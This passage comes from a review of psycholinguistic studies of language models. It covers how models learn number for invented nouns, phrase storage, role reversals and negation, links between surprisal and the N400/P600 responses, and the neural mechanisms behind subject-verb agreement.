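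The order in which a model learns does not settle the question either. Jian and Manning found that GPT-2 small distinguished classes of verbs, such as verbs of giving and verbs of motion, about 50 training steps before it distinguished the verbs within a class, and took this as a sign that abstraction comes first. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, applied the same criteria to simulated learners that store each verb's record separately and have no classes. One such learner seemed to learn classes first in 85% of runs. Another showed either order, depending on how strongly single observations moved its estimates. The criteria are partly responsible, because a tiny difference between classes counts if it is consistent, whereas differences within a class must reach a fixed size.

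### Learning number from a picture

When a model learns a new plural noun from text, neighbouring words such as "these" and "are", or a final "-s", usually show that the noun is plural. The model might then succeed by tracking which words occur together. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, removed those clues by using vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

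One experiment added two new word vectors to Qwen3-VL, one for an invented singular noun and one for its plural, and froze everything else. The new words had no spelling, and their vectors started near the average of the vectors for 28 real nouns in both singular and plural forms. In the picture condition, the model received pictures of one or two imaginary creatures with captions that were the same for both nouns, such as "Look at the ___". In the text condition, it received only sentences that showed whether the noun was singular or plural, such as "The ___ shook its tail". Each noun had 15 training examples in each condition.

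Studdiford and Misra then tested whether the model preferred "jumps" or "jump" after the new nouns, sometimes with up to three other nouns in between. The 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL scored above chance in both conditions, but lower than they did with real nouns. After training with pictures, the smaller version averaged 74.4%. It scored 67.4% with a different creature and 69.5% with pink blobs.

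The pictures show how many things the new noun refers to, while the surrounding text does not. The models must therefore connect the number of things in an image with grammatical number. They may still have learned this connection from co-occurrence, since earlier training had paired images of several things with plural nouns, and plural nouns with plural verbs.

During training, the new vectors moved towards those of real singular or plural nouns, and they moved further in the picture condition. Studdiford and Misra had already developed four kinds of causal intervention on real nouns that switch the model's choice of verb. These also worked on the new nouns, with no significant difference between the two conditions (p = 0.65). This is good evidence that new and real nouns share a mechanism, but weaker evidence that the source of learning makes no difference. In a replication with four more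 pairs of vectors, one of the interventions worked less well for nouns learned from pictures when other nouns came between the noun and its verb.

These results fit parts of both theories. The new nouns came to behave like plurals by growing to resemble known plurals, as exemplar theories predict. But in doing so they acquired a property common to hundreds of nouns, which is close to what proponents of the other theory call an abstraction.

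### Phrases that people may store whole

Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, review evidence that speakers often retrieve phrases such as "bread and butter" whole instead of assembling them from their parts. Bybee and Scheibman found in 1999 that speakers shorten "don't" more in "I don't know" than in rarer phrases such as "I don't go", which is hard to explain if "don't" is the same stored unit in both. Morgan and Levy found that people order rare pairs joined by "and" according to general preferences, such as putting the shorter word first, but order common pairs the way they have usually met them. Kapatsinski and colleagues asked participants to respond when they heard "up". Participants responded faster in moderately frequent phrases than in rare ones, but more slowly again in the most frequent, possibly because "up" had become harder to pick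 out of the whole phrase.

Phrase frequency helps separate storage from composition. If people assemble a phrase from its words, its difficulty should depend on those words and how they combine, not on how often people have met that exact combination. Researchers also measure predictability, the odds that "up" follows a given verb. Suppose a corpus contains "go" 100,000 times, 2,000 of them before "up", and "conjure" 500 times, 400 of them before "up". "Go up" is five times as frequent as "conjure up", but the odds of "up" are 1 to 49 after "go" and 4 to 1 after "conjure".

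Houghton and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the hidden state of "up" as an ordinary preposition from the hidden states of other words. They then applied the probes to "up" in phrases such as "pick up". The more frequent or predictable the phrase, the less its "up" resembled the preposition. This held in three small models trained on about as much text as a person might encounter, and in the larger OLMo-3 7B. Frequent phrases often have special meanings, so they repeated the test with probes that also learned from words containing "up", such as "cup". The effect of frequency remained in all four models, but the effect of predictability disappeared in one small model and reversed in another.

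They conclude that the models store frequent phrases whole. However, a transformer adjusts every word's state to its context, so "up" would change somewhat even if the model assembled the phrase from separate words. The change was also modest, since at the average scores reported, the first set of probes still identified "up" with over 99% confidence. The results show that the representation of "up" becomes more specific to a phrase as the phrase becomes more common. Storing phrases whole would predict this pattern, but the pattern could also arise without it.

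Models also learn the usual order of pairs such as "radio and television". Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, found that models rely more on the orders they have seen than on general preferences. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 pairs in each of eight languages. Six open models usually preferred the more common order but matched the strength of the preference less well. Probes partly recovered that strength from the middle and later layers of Qwen3-4B, and shifting the hidden states along the direction a probe had found changed the model's preferences.

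### "Walk" as a noun and as a verb

The same research group later turned from phrases to single words used in two grammatical roles. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, asked whether a model represents "walk" as a verb by combining what it knows about "walk" with what it knows about verbs, or whether the combination has something of its own. They averaged the hidden states of each word i in each class c and split the average into four parts:

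M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α is what the word contributes in either class, β is what the class contributes for every word, and γ is the remainder. For example, one entry of the vector might average 1 for "walk" as a noun, 7 for "walk" as a verb, 5 for "plan" as a noun and 7 for "plan" as a verb, which makes the overall average 5. "Walk" averages 1 less than that, and nouns average 2 less, so addition predicts 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 for "walk" as a noun. The actual value is 1, so γ is −1. This is an interaction in the same sense as in a two-by-two experiment, and the researchers use its size to measure item-specific storage. Noise would also produce a remainder, so they split the occurrences of each word into halves and counted only what the two halves had in common.

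The study covered 78 words that occur as both noun and verb, and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object, in six collections of English text. The models came from two families at three matched sizes. The OPT-BabyLM models have 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 100 million words in 20 passes. The Pythia models have 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. The table gives each part's share of the structure in the last layer, with the range across the three sizes.

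| Contrast and model family | Word (α) | Class (β) | Interaction (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb, OPT-BabyLM | 81–84% | 5–7% | 10–13% |
| Noun or verb, Pythia | 66–69% | 8–10% | 24–25% |
| Subject or object, OPT-BabyLM | 89–90% | 4–5% | 5–7% |
| Subject or object, Pythia | 83–84% | 7–8% | 9% |

The interaction was almost absent before the first layer and grew with depth. It differed more between model families than between model sizes, possibly because Pythia was trained on much more text, although the content of the text differed too. The percentages exclude variation between occurrences of the same word. This variation made up 56 to 72% of a hidden state, and the interaction only 2 to 8%.

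The word and class parts pointed in nearly independent directions, but the interaction overlapped with both and also seemed to carry information about class. After removing the direction that separates the two classes across all words, the researchers trained probes to tell the uses of each word apart. In the largest models, the probes were 90 to 94% accurate for nouns and verbs and 80 to 84% for subjects and objects, where chance was 50%. These probes worked on individual occurrences, which still contain traces of the surrounding words. In a separate check, the preceding context predicted only 8 to 21% of the interaction, but that check did not test the probes.

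Houghton and colleagues conclude that the representations are both abstract and holistic. The evidence supports the abstract part well, since words share a class direction. The interaction may not amount to storage, because the noun "park" and the verb "park" can mean unrelated things, and such differences would produce an interaction in any model that represented them. This may be why the interaction is smaller for subjects and objects, where the noun usually keeps its meaning.

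The researchers also trained small networks on artificial languages in which word and class simply added up. Networks with a non-linear activation function still developed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, against the 5% expected by chance. The researchers see this as support for the view that even fully regular forms can acquire their own representations, but it could equally be a by-product of non-linear computation. The effect was tiny, about 0.6% of the structure in the widest networks, so it is unlikely to account for most of the interaction in the language models. The study covers only English, two contrasts and models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. It did not test whether more frequent combinations have larger interactions, which would connect its measure to the human evidence for storage.

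### Counting what a model has read

Both kinds of test depend on knowing what was in the training data. An invented word doesn't test generalisation if it was in that data, and "wug" now appears in many textbooks and web pages. For this reason, Studdiford and Misra called their creature a "snarple" when they generated pictures of it. For familiar phrases, researchers need frequencies from the model's training data. Yang and colleagues took theirs from separate web corpora, so differences between those corpora and the training data may explain some of the mismatch in the strength of preferences. Although OLMo-3's training data are open, Houghton and colleagues still had to approximate the frequencies for "up", because the searchable index they used covered an earlier version of the data.

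When the training data are not public, researchers can limit the problem in other ways. *MORFES* favours real words that occur no more than about once per million words, so recall is less likely but still possible. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) constructs invented words directly as vectors. Their similarity to the nearest real word averaged 0.17 to 0.24, compared with about 0.7 for real words.

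Open training data allow more decisive experiments. Hofmann and colleagues could confirm that their invented words were absent from GPT-J's training data, and could fit the rival theories to the same text. Researchers can also remove a construction from the data and train a new model on the rest. Misra and Mahowald did this in 2024 with phrases such as "a beautiful five days". Their models still learned to prefer the correct word order, apparently from related constructions that remained.

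## Role reversals and negation

"The waitress served the customer" and "The customer served the waitress" contain the same words, and "A robin is not a bird" differs from "A robin is a bird" by only one word. A model that tracks which words go together, but not how the sentence combines them, will treat the two sentences in each pair much alike. Psycholinguists studied such pairs in people because one common measure of comprehension often comes out the same for both sentences.

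### Two brain responses

The measure is the N400, a wave of electrical activity that electrodes on the scalp pick up about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Unexpected words produce a larger N400 than expected ones. Researchers measure how expected a word is with a cloze task, in which participants complete an unfinished sentence without time pressure. A word's cloze probability is the share of participants who choose it.

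Words with a higher cloze probability usually produce a smaller N400, but not when two nouns swap roles. In 2016, Chow and colleagues compared "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had served" with a version that swaps "customer" and "waitress". Across such sentence pairs, a verb's cloze probability was 0.233 higher on average in the context that suited it, yet the N400 at the verb was about the same in both. Fischler and colleagues had found a similar mismatch for negation in 1983. "Bird" produced a smaller N400 than "tree" both after "A robin is a" and after "A robin is not a", where "bird" makes the sentence false.

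The P600, a later positive wave, appears roughly 600 to 1,000 milliseconds after a word and grows when the word is ungrammatical or implausible in its sentence. Krieger and colleagues review evidence that a word's association with its context, which reduces the N400, leaves the P600 unchanged. In the restaurant experiment described earlier, "menu" produced the same N400 whether John had just entered the restaurant or left it, but a larger P600 if he had left. On one theory, the N400 reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from memory, and the P600 reflects the effort of fitting that meaning into the sentence. "Served" would then be easy to retrieve after "waitress" and "customer" in either order, and the only difficulty would be working out who served whom.

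People's cloze answers show that they can understand who did what, so a missing N400 effect does not mean that they have failed to. Likewise, a model may distinguish the roles even if its probabilities barely change.

### Ettinger's tests of BERT

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) turned materials from these human studies into tests of two sizes of BERT. The role test has 88 sentences from Chow and colleagues, each missing its verb. The main negation test has 72 items, which pair each of 18 nouns, such as "robin", with a true and a false category, with and without "not".

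| Share of cases in which… | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| people's most common verb was among the model's top five | 27.3% | 37.5% |
| the verb was more probable in the suitable context than in the reversed one | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| it was more probable there by over 0.01 | 31.8% | 43.2% |
| the right category was among the top five after "A robin is a" | 100% | 100% |
| the true category was more probable than the false one, without "not" | 100% | 100% |
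| the true category was more probable than the false one, with "not" | 0% | 0% |

The role results depend heavily on the measure. BERT-large's first choice was "served" for both orders of "waitress" and "customer", so a test based on that choice would count the reversed version as a failure. But the probability of "served" was 0.6 higher in the suitable order, so the model did distinguish the two orders. The top-five test is also strict because people often disagreed about the verb. Even so, most of the differences in probability were tiny compared with those in people's answers. Ettinger attributes the errors to weak knowledge of events, or of what the roles imply, rather than to an inability to distinguish word orders.

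A third test used 34 short stories that require an inference. In one, a woman's kiss leaves red marks on a man's face, and he asks her to stop wearing something. The right answer is "lipstick", but people's N400 responses suggest that they also somewhat expect "mascara", which belongs to the same category. BERT-large gave the right word a higher probability than the incorrect alternatives in 79.4% of the stories, but ranked it among its five most probable words in only 52.9%.

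The 0% for negation is not decisive, because the test compares truth with probability. "A robin is not a tree" is true, but few writers have a reason to say it, because people usually deny things that someone might believe. A model that handled "not" perfectly could still assign "bird" a higher probability than "tree" in that position. Ettinger also tried 16 contexts from a later human study, half of them more natural, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". BERT-large assigned the true word a higher probability in all of the natural negative sentences and in none of the less natural ones. Ettinger suspects that the natural statements are simply more common in the training text. With only eight contexts of each kind, the contrast is suggestive at best, but it shows that "not" sometimes affects BERT's predictions.

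### Negated facts and misleading primes

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test on BERT, ELMo and Transformer-XL, using 42,867 fill-in-the-blank statements of fact negated with "not" or a similar word. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". Across eight groups of facts, its first choice stayed the same after negation in 0.3 to 54.2% of cases, and for one version of ELMo the figure reached 89.4%. In most groups, replacing the subject, for example "Einstein" with "Newton", changed the model's ranking of possible answers more than adding "not" did.

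Many of these negated sentences have no single right answer. Someone who died in Paris did not die in thousands of other cities, and Kassner and Schütze acknowledge that the model had no option to abstain. Their next experiment avoided the problem with an artificial language of 200 subjects and 20 adjectives, in which positive and negative sentences were equally common and "x is good" always implied "x is not bad". A BERT trained from scratch on these sentences completed about 90% of the training examples correctly but only 20% of the new ones. After fine-tuning on sentences labelled true or false, BERT classified every new sentence correctly. BERT's architecture can therefore learn negation from labelled examples, though it did not learn it from word prediction alone.

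In a variant of semantic priming, Kassner and Schütze also put a misleading word before statements that BERT-large had completed correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", the model answered "talk". When the misleading word was a strong competitor of the right answer, accuracy fell by 30 to 100 percentage points, depending on the group of facts. Random words usually reduced accuracy less. The effect remained even with twenty neutral sentences between the misleading word and the statement.

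Both studies tested models from 2019 or earlier. The largest BERT has only 340 million parameters, and its 0% on negation does not predict how current systems perform. The fine-tuning result suggests that one reason is chat models' extensive further training on answering questions, which BERT did not receive.

### Three ways to make a verb implausible

Swapping two nouns is only one way to change who did what, and earlier studies had left open whether models use roles or rely only on which nouns can act. Kauf and colleagues found in 2023 that models reliably scored sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop" higher than ones like "The laptop bought the teacher", but only when one participant was animate and the other was not.

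Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) compared three manipulations from published N400 experiments in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*. They tested seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, two of BERT, and two of RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. For each sentence pair, they subtracted the verb's surprisal in the plausible version from its surprisal in the implausible one.

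| Manipulation | Example | Human N400 | Surprisal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the nouns (120 pairs) | "which customer the waitress served" / "which waitress the customer served" | Little or no difference | Smallest; about zero in GPT-2 small |
| Change the verb form (96 pairs) | "The hearty meal was devoured" / "was devouring" | Little or no difference | Largest |
| Replace a noun (120 pairs) | "which illustrator the author had hired" / "which readers the author had hired" | Clear difference | Intermediate |

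Like people, all seven models responded more to a replaced noun than to swapped nouns. But the N400 is insensitive to both manipulations of roles, whereas the models responded more strongly to one than to the other. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models do not use a single abstract process to relate verbs to roles and probably rely on associations with particular words. "Devoured" and "devouring" may be separate items in a model's vocabulary, each associated with the words it typically appears with.

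The conclusion is plausible, but the two manipulations are not well matched. Swapping the nouns leaves the verb unchanged, whereas changing the verb form compares the surprisal of two different words, which may differ in frequency. In the "devouring" example, a model could also detect the anomaly just from the fact that meals do not eat. A model could represent roles abstractly and still show a larger effect when the verb form changes, because it has more cues to use. The results show that surprisal does not isolate role knowledge, but they are weaker evidence that models lack it.

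### Surprisal and the two brain responses

If surprisal measured the same thing as the N400, it would be small wherever the N400 is small. Krieger and colleagues tested this with data from three German experiments, including the one about the restaurant. They used two versions of GPT-2, with 176 and 876 million parameters, and LeoLM, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

| Experiment | N400 | P600 | Model surprisal |
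|---|---|---|---|
| A man sharpened or ate "the axe", after a clause about stacking wood or watching a film | Larger if "axe" is unexpected or unrelated | Larger only if unexpected | Higher in both cases |
| John entered or left a restaurant, or entered an apartment, then opened "the menu" | Larger only after "apartment" | Larger in both implausible versions, once corrected for overlap with the N400 | Follows association in the smallest model; also expectation in the largest |
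| Someone dismissed, weighed or signed "the tourist", after a passage that repeats "tourist" | No difference | Grows with implausibility | Higher in both less plausible versions, with little difference between them |

The N400 and P600 show different patterns in these experiments, so no single number could match both, and surprisal matched neither consistently. In the restaurant experiment, the smallest model came closest to the N400, apparently because it did not lower the probability of "menu" enough after John had left. LeoLM's surprisal did rise for the implausible word, which predicted an N400 difference that people did not show. None of the models reproduced the corrected P600 pattern.

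Krieger and colleagues argue that the P600 is the better index of surprisal as the theory defines it, since a word's true probability should depend on everything that makes it likely, not just on association. They expect the surprisal of better models to track the P600 more closely. Their results tend to support this, but in the "tourist" experiment the smallest model's surprisal fit the P600 best overall. If the retrieval theory is right, a small model's surprisal partly resembles the retrieval of associated words, while a larger model's is somewhat closer to the effort of building a coherent interpretation. This also fits GPT-2 small's near-zero response to swapped nouns, although none of the German experiments tested role reversals or negation.

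### Role information in the hidden states

Lee and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the verb to classify the verb as plausible or implausible. For swapped nouns, the probes stayed near chance in GPT-2 small but reached about 70% in GPT-2 medium and BERT-large. In RoBERTa-large they reached about 90% before falling to about 70% in the last layers. Output measurements can therefore underestimate what a model represents internally. The probes were almost perfect for "devoured" and "devouring", but that result is uninformative because the verb's ending alone gives the answer.

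Lee and colleagues also looked for the attention head, one of the parallel attention mechanisms in each layer, with the strongest attention from the verb to its subject. In GPT-2 small, this head gave the subject a weight of 0.53 and the object about 0.18, in both the plausible and the reversed sentences. They infer that the model finds the subject but makes little use of it when predicting the verb. However, the subject in these sentences is also the noun nearest to the verb, so a head that attends to the nearest noun would produce the same weights.

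Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared how BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 and Persimmon (8 billion parameters) represent sentences. In all four models, the representation of "The lawyer saved the author" was closer to that of "The author saved the lawyer" than to that of "The author was saved by the lawyer". People judged the passive sentence, which keeps the same roles, to be more similar. A second experiment used 1,200 sentences in 12 structures to test whether linear probes could detect if two sentences assigned the same roles. Their accuracy was mostly below 60%, where chance was 50%. But a classifier using the weights of one attention head in BERT reached 79%.

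Denning and colleagues conclude that models can extract roles but that roles influence their hidden states only weakly. The similarity result supports the second claim, since overall similarity reflects whatever takes up most of the vector. The low probe accuracy is harder to interpret. Suppose a state encoded "the man is the agent" as 1 and "the woman is the agent" as −1. Matching sentences would differ by 0 and mismatched ones by 2 or −2, and a linear probe on the difference cannot separate 0 from both 2 and −2. But the classifier that did better on the attention weights was also linear, so this may not fully explain the low accuracy.

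Newer models can be asked directly who did what. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, gave three models sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, in active, passive and more complex forms, and asked who had performed the action. Gemma-3-27B-IT, which has had further training to follow instructions, was right 99.0% of the time. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.6-27B, which have not, scored 88.3% and 79.0%. The best of these models can therefore essentially solve this task for simple English sentences. In other areas too, asking can reveal knowledge that surprisal misses. *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) studied contexts that make people expect something unusual, such as a story about someone who never acts as expected. Model surprisal did not show this human effect, but it appeared in most of these contexts when models drew conclusions afterwards.

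Correct answers do not show that a model represents "agent" in the same way for every noun. When Dawlah and colleagues trained and tested linear probes on the same noun pairs, the probes recovered the roles from the state at the end of the sentence with 97.5 to 98.9% accuracy. When they trained on two pairs and tested on a third, accuracy fell to about 28%, well below chance, which they attribute to the probing set-up. Probes on the state at the noun itself transferred to new pairs with 59 to 64% accuracy. The states clearly distinguish a doctor treating a nurse from a nurse treating a doctor, but the evidence for a role code common to all nouns is modest.

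Dawlah and colleagues also intervened on a small part of the hidden state, made up of directions that each raise the probability of a particular word. Probes recovered almost no role information from this part. But removing its ten most active directions at the noun lowered Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on the role question from 99.0% to 74.0%, while the model still scored 92.0% when asked which person matched a professional cue. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The other two models showed no damage specific to roles. The removed directions may carry the noun's identity rather than its role, since the model needs both to name the agent, whereas a professional cue already points to the answer.

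## Subject-verb agreement and its errors

"The key to the cabinets are rusty" is ungrammatical, but English speakers sometimes produce such sentences and sometimes overlook the error when they read one. The verb agrees with the nearer noun, "cabinets", instead of "key". Bock and Miller recorded these errors in 1991 by giving participants the beginning of a sentence to complete. Participants used the wrong verb form more often when the noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, especially when that noun was plural. Psycholinguists call this effect agreement attraction and the misleading noun an attractor.

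Choosing the right verb form requires identifying the subject, which no rule based only on word order can do reliably. Matching the verb to the nearest noun gives the wrong form after "The key to the cabinets". Matching it to the first noun works there but fails in "The toys that the boy likes", where "likes" agrees with "boy". Counting back a fixed number of words also fails, because any number of words can separate a subject from its verb. Agreement has therefore become a standard test of whether language models represent sentence structure, and researchers also use it as a comparison case in studies of questions and relative clauses.

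A leading explanation of the human errors is cue-based retrieval. On this account, readers store each noun in memory with its features, and an unexpected verb triggers a search for a noun with matching features. Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, illustrate the account with three features that "are" requires of its subject:

| Noun | Plural | Nominative (the case of subjects) | In subject position | Cues matched |
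|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | no | yes | yes | 2 of 3 |
| cabinets | yes | yes | no | 2 of 3 |
| cabinet | no | yes | no | 1 of 3 |

In "The key to the cabinets are", no noun matches all three cues, so readers usually notice the error. But "cabinets" matches as many cues as "key" does, so readers sometimes retrieve it and accept the verb. They are much less likely to retrieve "cabinet" in "The key to the cabinet are".

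The account also fits the conditions under which attraction occurs. In 2009, Wagers and colleagues found that people read the verb faster in "The key to the cabinets were" than in "The key to the cabinet were". When the verb was correct, the attractor made little difference. They suggest that readers predict a singular verb from a singular subject, so a correct verb triggers no search. Attraction was also largely absent after plural subjects.

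### Recurrent networks and harder sentences

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested neural networks on agreement at a large scale in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They extracted about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia and trained a small LSTM on 9% of them to predict whether the next verb was singular or plural. The LSTM made errors in 0.83% of new cases.

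Most of those cases were easy. A control network that received only the common nouns, in order, made errors in 4.2% of them. Linzen and colleagues therefore concentrated on sentences with attractors. They excluded those that also had an intervening noun of the same number as the subject, because that noun might offset an attractor's influence. With four attractors, the full network's error rate was 17.6%, while the noun-only networks' error rates reached 84%. Always making the verb agree with the nearest noun would have been wrong every time. The full network must have used other words, such as "of" and "that", which mark where phrases begin. When a relative clause without "that" separated the subject and verb, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are", the error rate was 25%, compared with 9.9% when the clause began with a word such as "that".

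This network had been trained on the agreement task itself. When Linzen and colleagues trained the same kind of network to predict words instead, it made errors in 6.78% of cases and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. A Google language model with about a billion parameters made errors in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that networks do not learn agreement from word prediction alone.

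Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned that conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They tuned an LSTM language model more carefully, and it performed almost as well as the directly trained network on the same test sentences. The earlier test had also let networks use meaning as a clue. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could choose "bark" because it associates barking with dogs. To prevent this, they replaced each content word with a random word of the same grammatical form, so that "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds".

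| Accuracy | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, original sentences | 92.1% | 81.0% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| LSTM, nonsense sentences | 85.5% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| LSTM limited to five-word windows, nonsense sentences | 78.0% | 58.2% | 77.5% | 85.7% |
| Counts of five-word sequences, nonsense sentences | 52.8% | 43.4% | 61.7% | 56.8% |

Italian speakers scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, so people lost about as much accuracy as the model did. The English figures are less reliable because they come from only 41 original sentences.

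In the nonsense sentences, models could not rely on knowing which nouns go with which verbs, but the word order and function words stayed the same. A rule such as "use the first noun's number" could therefore still work in many of them. Some Italian sentences also contained a nearer adjective with the same number as the correct answer. The LSTM with five-word windows did well, which suggests that nearby words were often enough to predict the answer. The full LSTM scored higher, which shows that it used more distant words too.

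### Number units and a syntax unit

Looking inside the network can reveal whether it follows such a rule. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) examined Gulordava's English LSTM, which has 1,300 recurrent units. They switched off one unit at a time by fixing its activation at zero, then repeated the agreement tests. Switching off one particular unit consistently reduced accuracy to about chance in the hardest sentences with singular subjects, and switching off another did the same for plural subjects. No other unit consistently had this effect.

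| Sentence opening | Full network | Without the singular unit | Without the plural unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | 54.2% | fell by less than 10% |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | fell by less than 10% | 48.0% |
| The boy, or The boys | 100% | fell by less than 10% | fell by less than 10% |

These units keep the subject's number in memory while other nouns go by. At each word t, an LSTM unit updates its memory C as follows:

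C(t) = f(t) · C(t−1) + i(t) · N(t)

N is the new information from the current word. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, and the input gate i sets how much of N enters. Both gates range from 0 to 1.

Suppose 0.9 stands for plural and −0.9 for singular, and the unit has stored 0.9 at "boys". At "car", the forget gate is close to 1 and the input gate close to 0, so the memory stays at about 1 × 0.9 + 0 × (−0.9) = 0.9. If both gates were at 0.5, the two values would cancel and the unit would lose the information. Just before the verb, the unit passes its content to the output layer, where it raises the probability of plural verbs relative to singular ones.

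The gates must open at the subject and stay closed to later nouns, which requires some information about sentence structure. To find the source of this information, Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe to predict how many phrases were still open at each word. They balanced the sentences so that the probe could not predict this number from word position alone. The probe relied heavily on a small group of units, and switching these off together made agreement less accurate in sentences with a noun between the subject and the verb.

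Unit 1150 in this group became active at the subject and stayed active until the subject's verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between. Its activity then dropped sharply. Its connections to the number units are exceptionally strong compared with the network's other connections. They push those units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, which are the settings needed to protect a stored grammatical number.

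Removing a number unit reduced agreement accuracy to chance, which is strong evidence for the unit's role. The evidence for unit 1150 is less direct. Lakretz and colleagues inferred its role from its activity and connections, and removing it alone did not reduce accuracy to chance. Other units presumably help to control the gates.

The mechanism also led to a prediction about people. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) reports similar number units in 19 of 20 Italian LSTMs. With so few units, a network should be able to track only one subject's number at a time over a long distance. The sentence "The boy that the farmers near the father watch knows the daughters" requires it to track two. As predicted, the main network studied usually got the outer verb ("knows") right, but it did worse than chance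 on the inner verb ("watch") when the two subjects differed in number.

Lakretz and colleagues then asked 61 Italian speakers to detect agreement errors in such sentences. Like the network, they missed more errors on the inner verb, but they stayed above chance. Adding a phrase between the inner subject and its verb greatly increased the network's errors when the subjects differed in number, but had no such significant effect on people. The network's errors therefore predicted which verb people would find harder, but not how well people would detect the errors.

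### Number in transformers

A transformer has less need to protect a stored number, because attention lets it look back at the subject directly. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, looked for the neurons involved, meaning individual entries in the hidden states. For "The mother behind the cars", they divided the probability of the wrong verb, "approve", by that of the right one, "approves". They then applied activation patching to one neuron at a time, giving it the value it takes when the subject is "mothers", and measured how the ratio changed:

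Effect = ratio after the change / original ratio − 1

If the ratio rises from 0.02 to 0.03, for example, the neuron's effect is 0.5.

In GPT-2, the effects increased towards the higher layers when the verb directly followed its subject. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers. Transformer-XL showed the same contrast, but XLNet, which learns to predict words in many different orders, did not. Finlayson and colleagues interpret the two patterns as two mechanisms, but a simpler explanation is possible. When the subject is the last word before the verb, the model can use its internal state at the subject to predict the verb. Otherwise it must first transfer the subject's grammatical number to a later word, and this extra step could change the pattern even if the rest of the mechanism were the same.

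Later studies traced how language models use the subject's number to choose the verb form. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) reports that in Gemma, one attention head writes the subject's number along a single direction in the hidden state, and neurons in later layers use it to promote singular or plural verbs. The same head does this in English and Spanish. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a similar sequence, in which early layers detect the subject's number and feed it to later components that promote matching verbs.

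*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tested the link between subject and verb in two-layer transformers trained on simple artificial sentences that offered no other clue to agreement. In three training runs, blocking attention from the verb's position to the subject in one layer reduced accuracy to about 50%. In a fourth, the same drop required blocking it in both layers. The result shows that a transformer can depend on this link, but it doesn't establish that larger models always do.

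*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) identifies a direction for grammatical number in the hidden states of six models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. Flipping the sign of the hidden state's component along that direction reversed agreement in generated text. The intervention applied only where a form of "be" was likely to come next, which limited side effects on other words.

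### What accuracy hides during training

A model that always chooses "is" and one that always agrees with the nearest noun can have the same average accuracy:

| Rule | key, cabinet | key, cabinets | keys, cabinet | keys, cabinets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose "is" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Agree with the nearest noun | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Agree with the subject | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

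Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, separated these conditions in Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. The models first preferred the more frequent verb form, which was "is" for the verb "be". Between about steps 128 and 512 of 143,000, they began matching the verb to the preceding noun. Accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects with plural attractors and fell for singular subjects with plural attractors. Average accuracy showed little of this change because the gains and losses partly cancelled out. Accuracy then improved in every condition.

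Michaelov and Arnett suggest that models first learn how frequent each word is, then which words follow each other, and then longer patterns. As this explanation predicts, models went through the stages later for verbs whose singular form takes two tokens. The early stages are good evidence that models use shallow rules, but the final improvement could come either from learning longer word patterns or from linking the verb to its subject.

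In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed the internal mechanism for agreement through training in Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M. They counted a pair such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both. Pythia-1B was correct on 99.0% of pairs by step 2,000 but 94.8% at the end of training, when all its errors involved attractors.

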